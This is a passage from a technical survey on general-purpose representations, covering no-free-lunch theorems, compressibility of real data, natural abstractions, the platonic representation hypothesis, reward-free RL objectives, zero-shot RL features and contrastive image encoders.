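The same repair works for encoders. Give each question h a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and define the cost of merging states s and t as

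D(s, t) = Σ w(h), summed over the questions with h(s) ≠ h(t).

When all tasks have equal weight, D is 1/2 for every pair of states. Other choices of the weights w can bring D close to 0 for some pairs, so merging those states causes almost no error. Disagreement about general-purpose representations is therefore largely about how to weight the tasks.

### Wolpert's theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning concerns learners. A learner is a rule that turns a set of labelled examples, the training set d, into predictions for new inputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners without assuming anything about which target function they face. The best-known version has four conditions:

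- The inputs and the possible labels form finite sets.
- Only predictions for inputs outside the training set count.
- Every wrong prediction costs 1 and every right one costs 0.
- The average runs over all target functions, with equal weight on each.

Under these conditions, any two learners 𝒜 and ℬ have the same expected error:

E(error | d, 𝒜) = E(error | d, ℬ).

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves the noise-free case by counting. If there are n inputs, k labels and m training examples, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ target functions agree with the training set. For any unseen input, each label is correct under exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions. So any prediction for that input is right for 1/k of them, however the learner arrived at it.

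Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the argument with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has already tasted six of them. Each of the other two can taste one of two ways, which gives four possible cases. Any learner predicts both tastes correctly in one case, one correctly in two cases, and neither in the remaining case.

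No-free-lunch results hold only under certain conditions. For squared error, for example, Wolpert (1995) found that some learners are better than others even without assumptions about the target. When the conditions do hold, the result is general enough to cover ways of choosing between methods. Researchers often choose by cross-validation, which means keeping the method that best predicts held-out data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this with keeping the worst method, and under those conditions the two procedures perform equally well.

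An encoder combined with a rule for training readouts is a learner, so the theorem applies to it. Take 100 different labelled mug states, 25 of them with the mug on the shelf. The readout gives the majority label it has seen for each code and guesses when a code is new. Its expected accuracy is:

| Encoder | All questions weighted equally, unseen states | All questions weighted equally, all states | Shelf question, all states |
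|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| On the shelf or not | 50% | 52% | 100% |

The encoders tie in the first column, as the theorem implies. The full state does better in the second only because its readout can memorise the 100 labels it has seen. If all questions counted equally, the best policy would be to store everything and memorise the labels. The order reverses in the last column because the weight is on one question that suits the smaller encoder.

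The theorem doesn't show that every encoder loses information. The full-state encoder is sufficient for all 2²⁵⁶ questions, so the counting argument doesn't apply to it, but a learner that uses it still does no better than chance on unseen states when all targets are weighted equally. The theorem also leaves open whether some encoder suits the tasks people set, because it doesn't specify which tasks those are.

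### The premise that all tasks count equally

As an argument against general-purpose representations, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. An encoder that merges two states fails every question that separates them.
2. Whichever two states it merges, half of all questions separate them.
3. All questions count equally.
4. So an encoder with any invariance at all fails at least half of what it is for, and no choice of invariances serves more questions than another with the same number of groups.

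The definitions establish the first premise and the count establishes the second, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling is equally likely, a learner has even odds of predicting the next label correctly however many examples it has seen, so all learners tie.

Wolpert responds that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving results about other distributions, and in the 2020 chapter he denies that the theorems are an argument for it. He also argued in 1996 that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that the real distribution favours their method. A different distribution could just as easily favour a rival method, and all learners again perform equally well when averaged over all distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average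 only moves the unjustified uniform weighting from learning problems to distributions over them. They also doubt that there is any objective probability distribution over learning problems.

Someone designing an encoder can avoid much of this dispute by letting the weight w(h) measure how often people will ask a question and how much a wrong answer matters to them, rather than treating it as a fact about the universe. The weights are then plainly unequal, since nobody has ever asked most of the 10⁷⁷ questions about the mug. But Wolpert is right that unequal weights are not enough to justify a particular method. A learner's expected performance depends on how well its predictions match the targets that actually occur, and an encoder likewise benefits only if the heavily weighted tasks ignore the same distinctions.

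Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that needs no weights. For any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Likewise, any encoder that merges two states does badly in some situation where an encoder that separates them does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend treating a standard learning method as taking two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that such a method has a justification relative to its model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

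An encoder's grouping is a model in this sense. It rules out all questions except the 2ᵏ whose answers are constant within each of its k groups, so those questions take fewer labels to learn.

### Real data are compressible

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, dispute the third premise with evidence about real data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it in a fixed programming language. Short programs are scarce, so at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of all n-bit strings have a program of n − k bits or fewer. The answers to a question about the mug form a 256-bit string, and at most one such string in 2¹⁵⁵ has a program of 100 bits or fewer. Equal weighting therefore puts nearly all the weight on questions whose answers can hardly be described more briefly than by listing them all.

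Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose n data points have labels drawn at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log K(p) + log(1/δ) + c),

where K(p) is the classifier's complexity and c is a small constant. The loss is the logarithmic loss described earlier, and ln C is the loss from guessing. To do much better than guessing on random labels, a classifier needs a program whose length grows with the number of labels, which amounts to memorising them.

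Compression also gives a test of whether real labels have structure. A classifier that predicts well can compress the labels, because a standard coding scheme uses only −log₂ p(y|x) bits for a label y that the classifier gave probability p(y|x). A correct yes-or-no label that got probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits instead of 1. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings even after adding the size of the compressed classifier, both on most of the tabular datasets they tried and on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Labels drawn uniformly at random would almost never compress this much.

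To test whether different domains share structure, researchers arranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks compressed the labels well enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new data. GPT-3, and even language models with random weights, also favoured number sequences generated by simple rules.

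This is strong evidence that equal weighting misdescribes real problems, and it explains how one learner can do well in many domains. But it is a better reply to Wolpert than to the counting argument, because simple questions can still distinguish every pair of states. In an image of a million pixels, the question "Is pixel number 481,516 brighter than mid-grey?" can be specified with about 20 bits to name the pixel and a short fixed program. A preference for simple tasks therefore gives no reason to ignore that pixel, and supports an encoder that keeps almost everything, combined with a readout that tries simple rules first.

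Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes complexities by at most a constant, but for a list of 256 answers the constant could exceed the differences that matter. A language with "grue" as a basic word makes "green" the complicated predicate. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) escapes the ugly duckling theorem by giving more weight to predicates with short programs. This makes some pairs of objects more alike than others, but the language determines which ones. Wolpert makes the related objection that earlier replies based on program length assume a particular distribution over problems, so they don't contradict his theorem.

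Later papers defend the reply in more modest terms. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) trains models on the output of random computations and reports that this helps when they are later fine-tuned. It claims that some patterns are common to all data produced by computation plus randomness, though not to all conceivable data. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) uses the phrase "inexpensive lunches" to mean that the data contain useful structure, but a learner needs enough examples to find it, and which structures it can find depends on its architecture and training algorithm.

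### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more direct reason why different tasks might ignore the same details. *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* describes his hypothesis that the information about a system that matters far away from it fits in a summary much shorter than a full description of the system. Under this hypothesis, humans use these summaries as concepts, and many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. If most tasks concern effects at a distance, those tasks can all ignore the details that the summaries omit.

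In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize this. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variable must have a counterpart in the other's model. In the simplest case, the data have two parts, and a variable is a natural latent if its value can be worked out from either part alone and, once that value is known, neither part gives further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions guarantee such a counterpart, and that no more general conditions do so without further constraints.

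The coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. If we split 20,000 flips into two halves, the halves are independent given the bias, and each half is enough to estimate the bias to within about a percentage point. The last flip fails the second condition, because the first half contains no information about it beyond the bias. This agrees with the earlier finding that the count of heads is enough for every decision about the bias but not for a question about one flip.

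Which features belong to the natural latent depends on how the data is divided. If the two parts are photographs of the same room from different angles, the mug's location and the picture on the wall can both belong to it. If they are photographs of the same mug in two unrelated rooms, only features of the mug can. The choice of parts therefore determines much of what counts as a nuisance. The latent may also omit a detail that a task requires, such as a hairline crack that an inspector needs to find in a turbine blade, because most of the crack's effects stay local until the blade breaks.

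Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan separate the mathematical claim from the empirical one in *Natural Abstractions*. The theorem about translation assumes that two agents already agree on their predictions. Experiments are needed to find out whether separately trained systems form the same abstractions.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim to see agreement between the representations of neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives. They propose that these networks are converging towards one statistical model of the reality behind the data. If the hypothesis is right, one representation might suit most tasks because it describes the world that all the tasks are about.

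The multitask argument is that fewer representations are competent at many tasks than at a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions. In the example with two bits A and B, there are 15 ways to group the four states. Four of these groupings are sufficient for reporting A, but only one is sufficient for reporting both A and B, and it separates all four states. Adding tasks therefore pushes encoders towards agreement by removing their invariances. A model that converged in this way would be sufficient for many tasks but minimal for hardly any of them.

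Huh and colleagues describe two further pressures towards convergence. They argue that larger networks are more likely to contain the best representation, if there is one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. But an objective can have several optima. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a state made up of two bits, A and B, must be compressed into one bit that allows the best possible reconstruction. The code B is optimal although it reveals nothing about A. If the bits are fair and independent, the codes A and A XOR B are just as good, so three models could each reach the optimum without any two of them sharing information. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that, for the networks it analyses, the layers of different networks are not aligned at almost all of the best solutions. The randomness of ordinary training favours the aligned solutions, but weight decay, a common penalty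 on large weights, counteracts this effect.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is provable. Events occur in sequence, and each sensor records every event in a one-to-one way, so no sensor loses information. Some contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, then arrive at codes whose inner product equals, up to a constant,

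log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. One-to-one sensors preserve these probabilities, so a model trained on images and one trained on text end up with the same similarities.

In Goodman's terms, the respect in which things count as similar here is that they tend to occur together. This is useful for many purposes, but not for telling apart two drugs that always stand side by side on a hospital shelf. They would get a high similarity, yet a nurse must not confuse them. The proof also assumes that no information is lost, whereas an ordinary caption omits most of what is in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in their tests more detailed captions produced better agreement.

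### How much models agree

To compare models, Huh and colleagues used pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. For each pair, they found the other images a vision model placed nearest to the image and the other captions a language model placed nearest to the caption. The alignment score is the average share of pairs that appear in both lists. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With 1,024 pairs and lists of ten neighbours, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

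They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark represented images more similarly. This is some evidence that common structure helps with the benchmark's tasks. But CLIP became less aligned with language models after further training on ImageNet classification, as expected if a narrower task calls for different invariances.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with a million image–caption pairs and found a weaker link between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision. A likely reason is that among a thousand varied images, the nearest neighbour of a dog may be any other dog, while among a million it has to match in breed, pose and setting. Models that agree on the broad category can still disagree on these details. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does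 It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but agreement between vision and language models remains well below agreement between models of the same kind.

Researchers also dispute how to measure similarity between models. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose an "Aristotelian" alternative. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that model size and comparing many layers can inflate similarity scores, so they corrected each score by comparing it with scores from randomly shuffled data. Most of the growth in overall geometric similarity then disappeared. Models still increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From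 Plato to Aristotle*, answer that taking the maximum over layers before the correction can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

None of these measures tests for merging, which the CLIP example showed is separate from distance. Two encoders can agree on nearly all neighbours even when only one preserves some small difference.

### What agreement would show

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. They may be converging on reality, or on what developers have in common, since most large models learn from overlapping internet data with similar architectures and objectives. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and favour designs that suit existing hardware.

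*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tried to separate what models learn from what they start with. Among language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained networks had an average similarity of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the models less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data statistics. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment, which Gröger and colleagues found to be among the measures inflated by model size, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But they show that models can score highly before they have learned anything about the world.

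The evidence is also thinnest for tasks that involve actions, since most of it comes from still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored. Huh and colleagues had already noted that robotics lacks a standard way to represent the state of the world, and their argument excludes systems built for a single narrow purpose.

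Even if different models' representations matched perfectly, they could all omit a distinction that some task needs. Suppose many driving systems like the one described earlier can each store only one bit, and an objective that rewards information makes them all record the lane instead of the rare pedestrian. Their codes then match perfectly, but none records whether a pedestrian is present. A standard alignment test would probably not reveal this omission. If one image in a thousand contains a pedestrian, a random sample of 1,024 images has a 36% chance of containing none, and one or two would hardly affect an average over the whole sample.

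## Learning state representations without a reward

We can sometimes work out exactly what information a training objective forces an agent's encoder to keep. In this section, a task is a reward function, and the designer has to train the encoder before anyone specifies the reward. Bisimulation doesn't help at that stage because it merges every state when there is no reward, as it did in the grid example.

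Without a reward, the data still record which states the agent visited and which actions it took. A reward-free objective uses part of this record, such as the next observation or the last action, in place of the missing target Y in the information bottleneck. That choice determines which distinctions the encoder may drop, even though no task is specified.

### What each objective can leave out

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the observation from its code. With enough capacity, reconstruction does not require it to merge any two states. When capacity is limited, it tends to drop details that cover few pixels, however important they are.

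*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyses three objectives based on how the state changes over time. Zₜ is the code at step t, and Aₜ is the action taken at that step.

- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), measures how much the current code and action reveal about the next code.
- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), measures how much the current code reveals about a later code when the action is unknown.
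- Inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), measures how much a later code reveals about the action to someone who knows the current code.

They call an objective sufficient if every encoder that maximises it merges two states only when each action has the same optimal value in both, a standard called Q* irrelevance. Their analysis assumes that the data cover all states and actions and that training finds the exact maximum.

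They tested the theory on a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. The table shows which features an encoder can omit and still maximise each objective.

| Feature on the screen | Forward | State-only | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling fruit, which the agent can't affect | must keep | must keep | can drop |
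| Gripper, which a single action opens or closes | must keep | can drop | must keep |
| Background circles redrawn at random in every frame | can drop | can drop | can drop |
| Background circles that bounce around predictably | must keep | must keep | can drop |

Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play in two fruit-catching games, froze them, and trained agents on the codes. With the inverse encoder, agents learned more slowly and ended with lower scores, and the fruit's position was hard to recover from the code. With the state-only encoder, predictions of the gripper's state were about as good as chance, so the best an agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward encoder worked well in both games, and its lead over the other two grew when random circles were added to the background.

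The researchers also trained agents to reproduce the optimal action values directly. The average error was about the same for good and bad encoders, but the resulting policies differed in quality. The researchers suggest that small value errors in a few states can greatly change the agent's behaviour, so a low average error is weak evidence that an encoder has kept the information the agent needs to act well.

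### Enough for every reward, and more than enough

Rakelly and colleagues prove that maximising forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. In outline:

1. The full state attains the maximum, so an encoder that also attains it loses no information about the next state.
2. Once the code and the action are known, the full current state therefore adds nothing to predictions of the next state.
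3. Later rewards depend on the current state and action only through the states that follow, so the full current state adds nothing to predictions of those rewards either.
4. Two states with the same code therefore give each action the same expected return, whatever the reward.

The proof does not cover rewards that also depend on the action. Suppose a screen shows a new random colour at each step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for pressing the matching button. If neither the colour nor the button affects the next state, an encoder can maximise forward information without recording the colour, in which case an agent that uses its codes can only guess which button to press.

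Sufficiency for all state-based rewards leaves little room for invariance. For any function v on the states, the reward

r(s) = v(s) − γ maxₐ E[v(s′) | s, a]

makes v the optimal value function. So if some action gives two states different chances of reaching the possible next states, we can choose v, and with it a reward, so that the action is worth more in one state than in the other. (An action's value here counts rewards from the next state onwards.) An encoder can merge two states for every reward only if each action gives both the same chances for what comes next. No two cells of the 3 × 3 grid meet this condition, so each cell needs its own code.

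An encoder that maximises forward information must keep even more, because it must keep anything predictable, including a clock on the wall. Rakelly and colleagues warn that an encoder with limited capacity might represent a complicated moving background at the expense of the fruit. They conjecture that no representation sufficient for every reward contains less information than the smallest one that maximises forward information. This conjecture looks too strong. Suppose a robot on a road can turn into a left or a right parking bay, and every action in either bay returns it to the road. The turn predicts the bay, so an encoder that maximises forward information must separate the bays. But the same future follows from both bays, so an agent that records the value of each turn while on the road can merge them whatever the reward.

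### A counterexample, state by state

Rakelly and colleagues use a four-state example to show that state-only prediction can merge states that need different actions. The transitions below have the same structure as their example. The agent earns a reward in state 2, and it collected the data by choosing actions at random.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
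| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

From state 0 or 3, the next state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. From state 1 or 2, it is equally likely to be 0 or 3. All four states are equally common, so the next state has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the current state but not the action leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the state-only information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

If the encoder instead merges states 0 and 3, the next code has only 1.5 bits of entropy. The next code is certain after state 1 or 2 but still a coin flip after the merged code, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The state-only information is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, the same as before, so this encoder also maximises the objective. But the quickest way to the reward is action a from state 0 and action b from state 3, and the merged code doesn't distinguish those states. Forward information does reflect this loss, falling from 2 bits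 to 1.

Value iteration, a standard planning method, assigns both actions at the merged code the same value, because each leads to state 2 half the time. An agent that chooses between them at random spends a quarter of its steps in state 2, though it could spend half of them there. Rakelly and colleagues likewise report a return of 0.5 with the merged representation and 1.0 with the original states.

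In this version of the example, the merged code still allows a much better policy. An agent that always takes action a soon alternates between states 0 and 2, losing at most two steps at the start. Value iteration can't identify this policy as better because its model averages over states 0 and 3. Q-learning had the same problem with the single code for the whole grid.

### What the agent does not control

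Inverse information fails for a different reason, which Rakelly and colleagues illustrate with a traffic light. Suppose a car can wait or go, and the encoder represents red and green lights identically. The next observation shows whether the car has moved, which is enough to identify the action perfectly without knowing the light's colour. An encoder can therefore maximise one-step inverse information and still leave a driving agent unable to tell when to stop.

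Requiring the code to predict the current reward as well doesn't fix this. If the car earns nothing while it waits, the reward is 0 at both red and green, so the merged code predicts it correctly. The colour affects rewards only after the car moves. Rakelly and colleagues prove the general point with a small example in which the merged states have equal rewards but the same action leads to different rewards later. The return again falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

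An encoder trained this way can also drop things the agent does control. Suppose a robot on a circular track of 12 cells moves left, moves right or stays, each with equal probability. A code that records only the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3 is enough to identify each move. But it merges cells 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the robot can't use it to tell whether it has reached its charger in cell 6. If the objective instead compares observations two steps apart, the remainders give no information about the first move, because the second move is equally likely to shift the remainder by 0, 1 or 2. The exact cell still gives some information, since the robot can be two cells further right only if it moved right both times. Longer gaps therefore push the encoder to keep more of the robot's position, although they don't guarantee that it keeps everything a reward may depend on.

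Researchers call a feature exogenous if the agent's actions don't affect it. Filtering out exogenous features removes clouds, shadows and passers-by from what a camera records, but it also removes the traffic light and the fruit. An exogenous feature matters for control if it changes which action is best. In another example from Rakelly and colleagues, turning on a car's headlights earns a reward in rain and a penalty in sunshine, so the agent needs to know the weather. If a robot instead earns 1 for putting the mug on the shelf and a separate bonus whenever the sun shines, it can ignore the weather, which changes how much it earns but not what it should do. Wind that blows a drone off course matters for almost any flying task, even if the reward doesn't depend directly on the wind.

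To prove that a method filters noise, theorists need a definition of noise. Efroni et al. (2022) and Lamb et al. (2022) used block models, in which a hidden state generates each observation and no observation can come from two different hidden states. For example, camera images of a robot arm may vary with sensor noise, but each image still determines the arm's exact pose. An ideal filter gives all images of the same hidden state the same code. This is safe only if the reward depends on the hidden state alone, which the designer must assume in advance.

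### Describing a goal by its distance from everywhere

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) prove that a representation can filter out such noise and still be sufficient for one family of tasks, each of which is to reach a given state as quickly as possible. The agent receives the current state and a representation of the goal, and they ask how much of the goal state that representation must keep.

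Their answer is to represent a goal g by its temporal distance from every state. If V*(s, g) is the best achievable discounted chance of reaching g from s, the distance d*(s, g) satisfies

V*(s, g) = γ^d*(s, g).

In a deterministic environment, this is the number of steps on the shortest path. In the 3 × 3 grid, the top right corner has these distances, arranged by starting cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
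|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The representation is sufficient because it gives the value of every possible next state, so an agent that knows the environment's dynamics can choose the action with the best expected value. Park and colleagues also prove that, in a block model, the representation is invariant to noise. Two images of the same hidden state are the same distance from every state, so they get the same representation.

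Two different hidden states never share a representation, because each goal is at distance 0 from itself and at a positive distance from every other hidden state. The representation therefore has exactly the invariances of the common refinement for all tasks of this kind. "Put the mug on the shelf and leave it in any position" is not a task of this kind, because many states satisfy it, and neither is "reach the shelf without spilling the coffee", because it also restricts the route.

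The noise in these models is drawn independently at each step, given the hidden state. A film playing in the background doesn't fit this assumption, because each frame helps to predict the next, so the frame has to be part of the hidden state. Two goal images of the same room that show different frames are then different goals. The guarantee also covers only the goal, and the policy still receives the current observation with all its noise.

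Nobody can store a distance from every possible camera image, so Park and colleagues approximate the representation with a vector. They train one network on states and another on goals so that the inner product of their outputs predicts a transformed version of the distance. They then use the goal network's output as the representation. They report that this representation consistently improved performance on 20 simulated movement and manipulation tasks. The proofs apply to the exact distances, so they don't guarantee that the learned vectors are sufficient or invariant.

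### One representation for all rewards

Zero-shot reinforcement learning poses the strongest challenge to the claim that no single representation suits every task. The agent first trains without rewards in one environment. It then receives a reward function and has to act well without further learning or planning. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes a method for this.

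Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compare it with an older approach, successor features. That approach starts with an encoder φ that gives each state d numbers, called features. The successor features of a state and action under a policy π are the expected discounted sum of the features of the states that follow:

ψπ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …].

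If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = z·φ(s), then the expected return is the same weighted sum of the successor features, z·ψπ(s, a). During training, the agent learns a policy for each of many weight vectors z. When it receives a new reward, it finds the weights that fit that reward best and uses the policy for those weights. If training is exact, that policy is optimal for the new reward whenever the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

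Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representations don't need features chosen in advance. The inner product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates how often the agent will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy π_z, relative to how common s′ is in the data. For a new reward r, the task code is z = E[r(s)B(s)], averaged over the data. Touati and Ollivier proved in 2021 that if the approximation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward.

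Meeting this condition exactly in a continuous environment requires infinitely many features. Touati and colleagues explain that with d features, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the numbers in B. Both methods therefore guarantee optimal behaviour only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. A finite environment allows exactness, for example with one feature per state, but then the features merge no states.

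In the grid, suppose the encoder has three features, one for each column, with value 1 inside the column and 0 elsewhere. If all cells are equally common in the data, the best-fitting weight for a column is the average reward of its three cells. A reward of 1 in the top row gets the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and so does a reward of 1 in the bottom row. The robot therefore follows the same policy for both, although it should move up for the first and down for the second. The 512 rewards counted earlier produce only 4³ = 64 different task codes, and the features fit a reward exactly only if it is constant within each column.

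These methods merge rewards rather than states, since the policy still sees the full state. This can happen even when the features distinguish every state. In a three-by-three grid, two features that give the row and column numbers distinguish all nine cells, but no weighted sum of them equals 1 in the central cell and 0 everywhere else. The restriction comes from the linear readout, as it did when a weighted sum couldn't compute the XOR of two bits.

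The methods can still work well for rewards that the features fit only approximately. Touati and colleagues tested them on 13 simulated movement tasks. With a good set of training data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of conventional agents trained on the same data with the reward included. Successor features did well when one method derived the features from the environment's dynamics, but gave inconsistent results with features from autoencoders, contrastive learning and several other methods. These results support the practical claim, but only for a small set of tasks that people chose, which covers few of the possible rewards.

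### Which rewards to treat alike

A designer who can afford only d features has to decide which rewards will share a policy. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the best choice from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the rewards the agent may face. He considers three:

- independent random rewards at every state and action, known as white noise;
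- a reward at a single random goal;
- rewards of random size and sign at several random places.

The same features are best for all three, which Ollivier calls surprising. This agreement looks like evidence for one ideal general-purpose representation.

The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. A penalty T on departures from this policy keeps the agent close to it, and the result holds up to an error of order 1/T². Under a strong penalty, the expected gain in return from a set of features is a quadratic function of the reward, so the average gain over a prior depends only on the average products of rewards at pairs of states. These products are the same in all three priors up to an overall scale and a constant that doesn't distinguish between states, so the priors are nearly equivalent for this calculation even though they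 look very different. A prior in which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards would have different average products and could require different features.

The best features also depend on the reference policy and the discount factor. When γ is close to 1 in a deterministic environment, they capture slow variation in reward across the whole environment. When γ is close to 0, they capture differences between the actions available in the same state. Ollivier also shows that the Bellman gap, a common measure of error in value estimates, can't be used to identify the best features, because its average size for white noise and random goals depends only on the number of independent features.

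Without the strong penalty, the three priors no longer agree. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that when several rewards share a task code, the best policy for that code is the optimal one for their average. If a code is equally likely to stand for a reward of 3 in the kitchen or a reward of 2 in the hall, the average is 1.5 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall. An agent that can reach either room and stay there should go to the kitchen every time, so it earns nothing when the reward is in the hall.

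The features themselves can become very narrow. Suppose an agent can go to any of nine places and stay there, the nine rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the task code is a single number. Ollivier proves that the best feature is then nonzero at only two places. The agent compares the rewards at those two places and goes to the better one, earning an average of 0.56 per step once it arrives. With a broader feature, used to compare the total reward of three places with that of three others, it earns only 0.33. But if the task is to reach one random goal, the narrow feature can't distinguish among the other seven places, while a feature that gives each of the nine places a different number identifies the goal exactly.

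Ollivier concludes that forward-backward features have "no reason to be optimal" if the prior is known, because a designer could then optimise the features for that prior. He also shows that the usual procedure for successor features, which fits the reward and then follows the policy for the fitted reward, is optimal on average if rewards are white noise. Successor features therefore rely on an implicit weighting of tasks.

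A white-noise prior over rewards resembles the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorems, because the reward in one state gives no information about the reward in another. It is less damaging here, since the agent receives the reward function and doesn't have to guess it from examples. The environment's dynamics also provide structure that the prior lacks, because they determine which states the agent can reach and how long it can stay there. But few users would want the narrow features that this prior can produce, and Ollivier suggests mixing several priors.

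### Training on tasks the agent can perform

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) found in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that raising the limit of d features can make performance much worse when the agent trains on randomly chosen tasks. Most methods draw the weight vector z uniformly from all directions in the feature space. The agent's possible behaviours occupy only a small part of that space, because its body and surroundings limit what it can do. When the space has many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to that part, so all policies earn almost the same return and the agent learns little about which is better.

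Bendib and colleagues draw the training tasks from the data instead. They take a stretch of recorded behaviour, add up its discounted features and use the direction of the total as a task vector. They then fit a distribution to many such vectors and sample from it during training. This improved average zero-shot performance by 20% in three simulated environments (a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot). The method beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and roughly matched it in the other two.

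The advantage of drawing tasks from the data grew with the number of features. With uniform sampling, scores often fell rapidly beyond 100 features, and at 750 and 1,000 features the policies failed almost completely on the walker and cheetah tasks. With tasks drawn from the data, performance stayed fairly stable. Mixing in some uniformly sampled tasks generally made the results worse. The encoder's training objective was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the choice of tasks for training the policies.

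The new sampling method works partly because the test tasks, such as walking, running and flipping, resemble behaviour that is possible in the environment and likely to appear in the data. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that the method may neglect feasible behaviours that are rare in the data, and that they tested it only on locomotion. The linear limit also remains. If two rewards have the same best-fitting weights, the agent follows the same policy for both, no matter how its designer chose the training tasks.

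## What general-purpose image encoders keep and discard

Many robots now use an image encoder that someone else trained, without any reward, on millions of photographs or video clips. As with the reward-free objectives above, the training method largely determines which details the encoder keeps. In this section, a task is either a question about an image, such as which flower it shows, or a job for a robot arm.

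### How altered copies create invariance

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on altered copies of the same image. One training step works like this:

1. Make two copies of a photograph and alter each at random, for example by cropping it, flipping it, shifting its colours or blurring it.
2. Encode both copies, along with some other photographs.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the two copies get similar codes and different photographs get dissimilar ones.

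If a copy has code z and its partner has code z⁺, a common loss is

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the codes z⁻ of the other photographs, every code has length 1, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when the copy is much more similar to its partner than to any other photograph.

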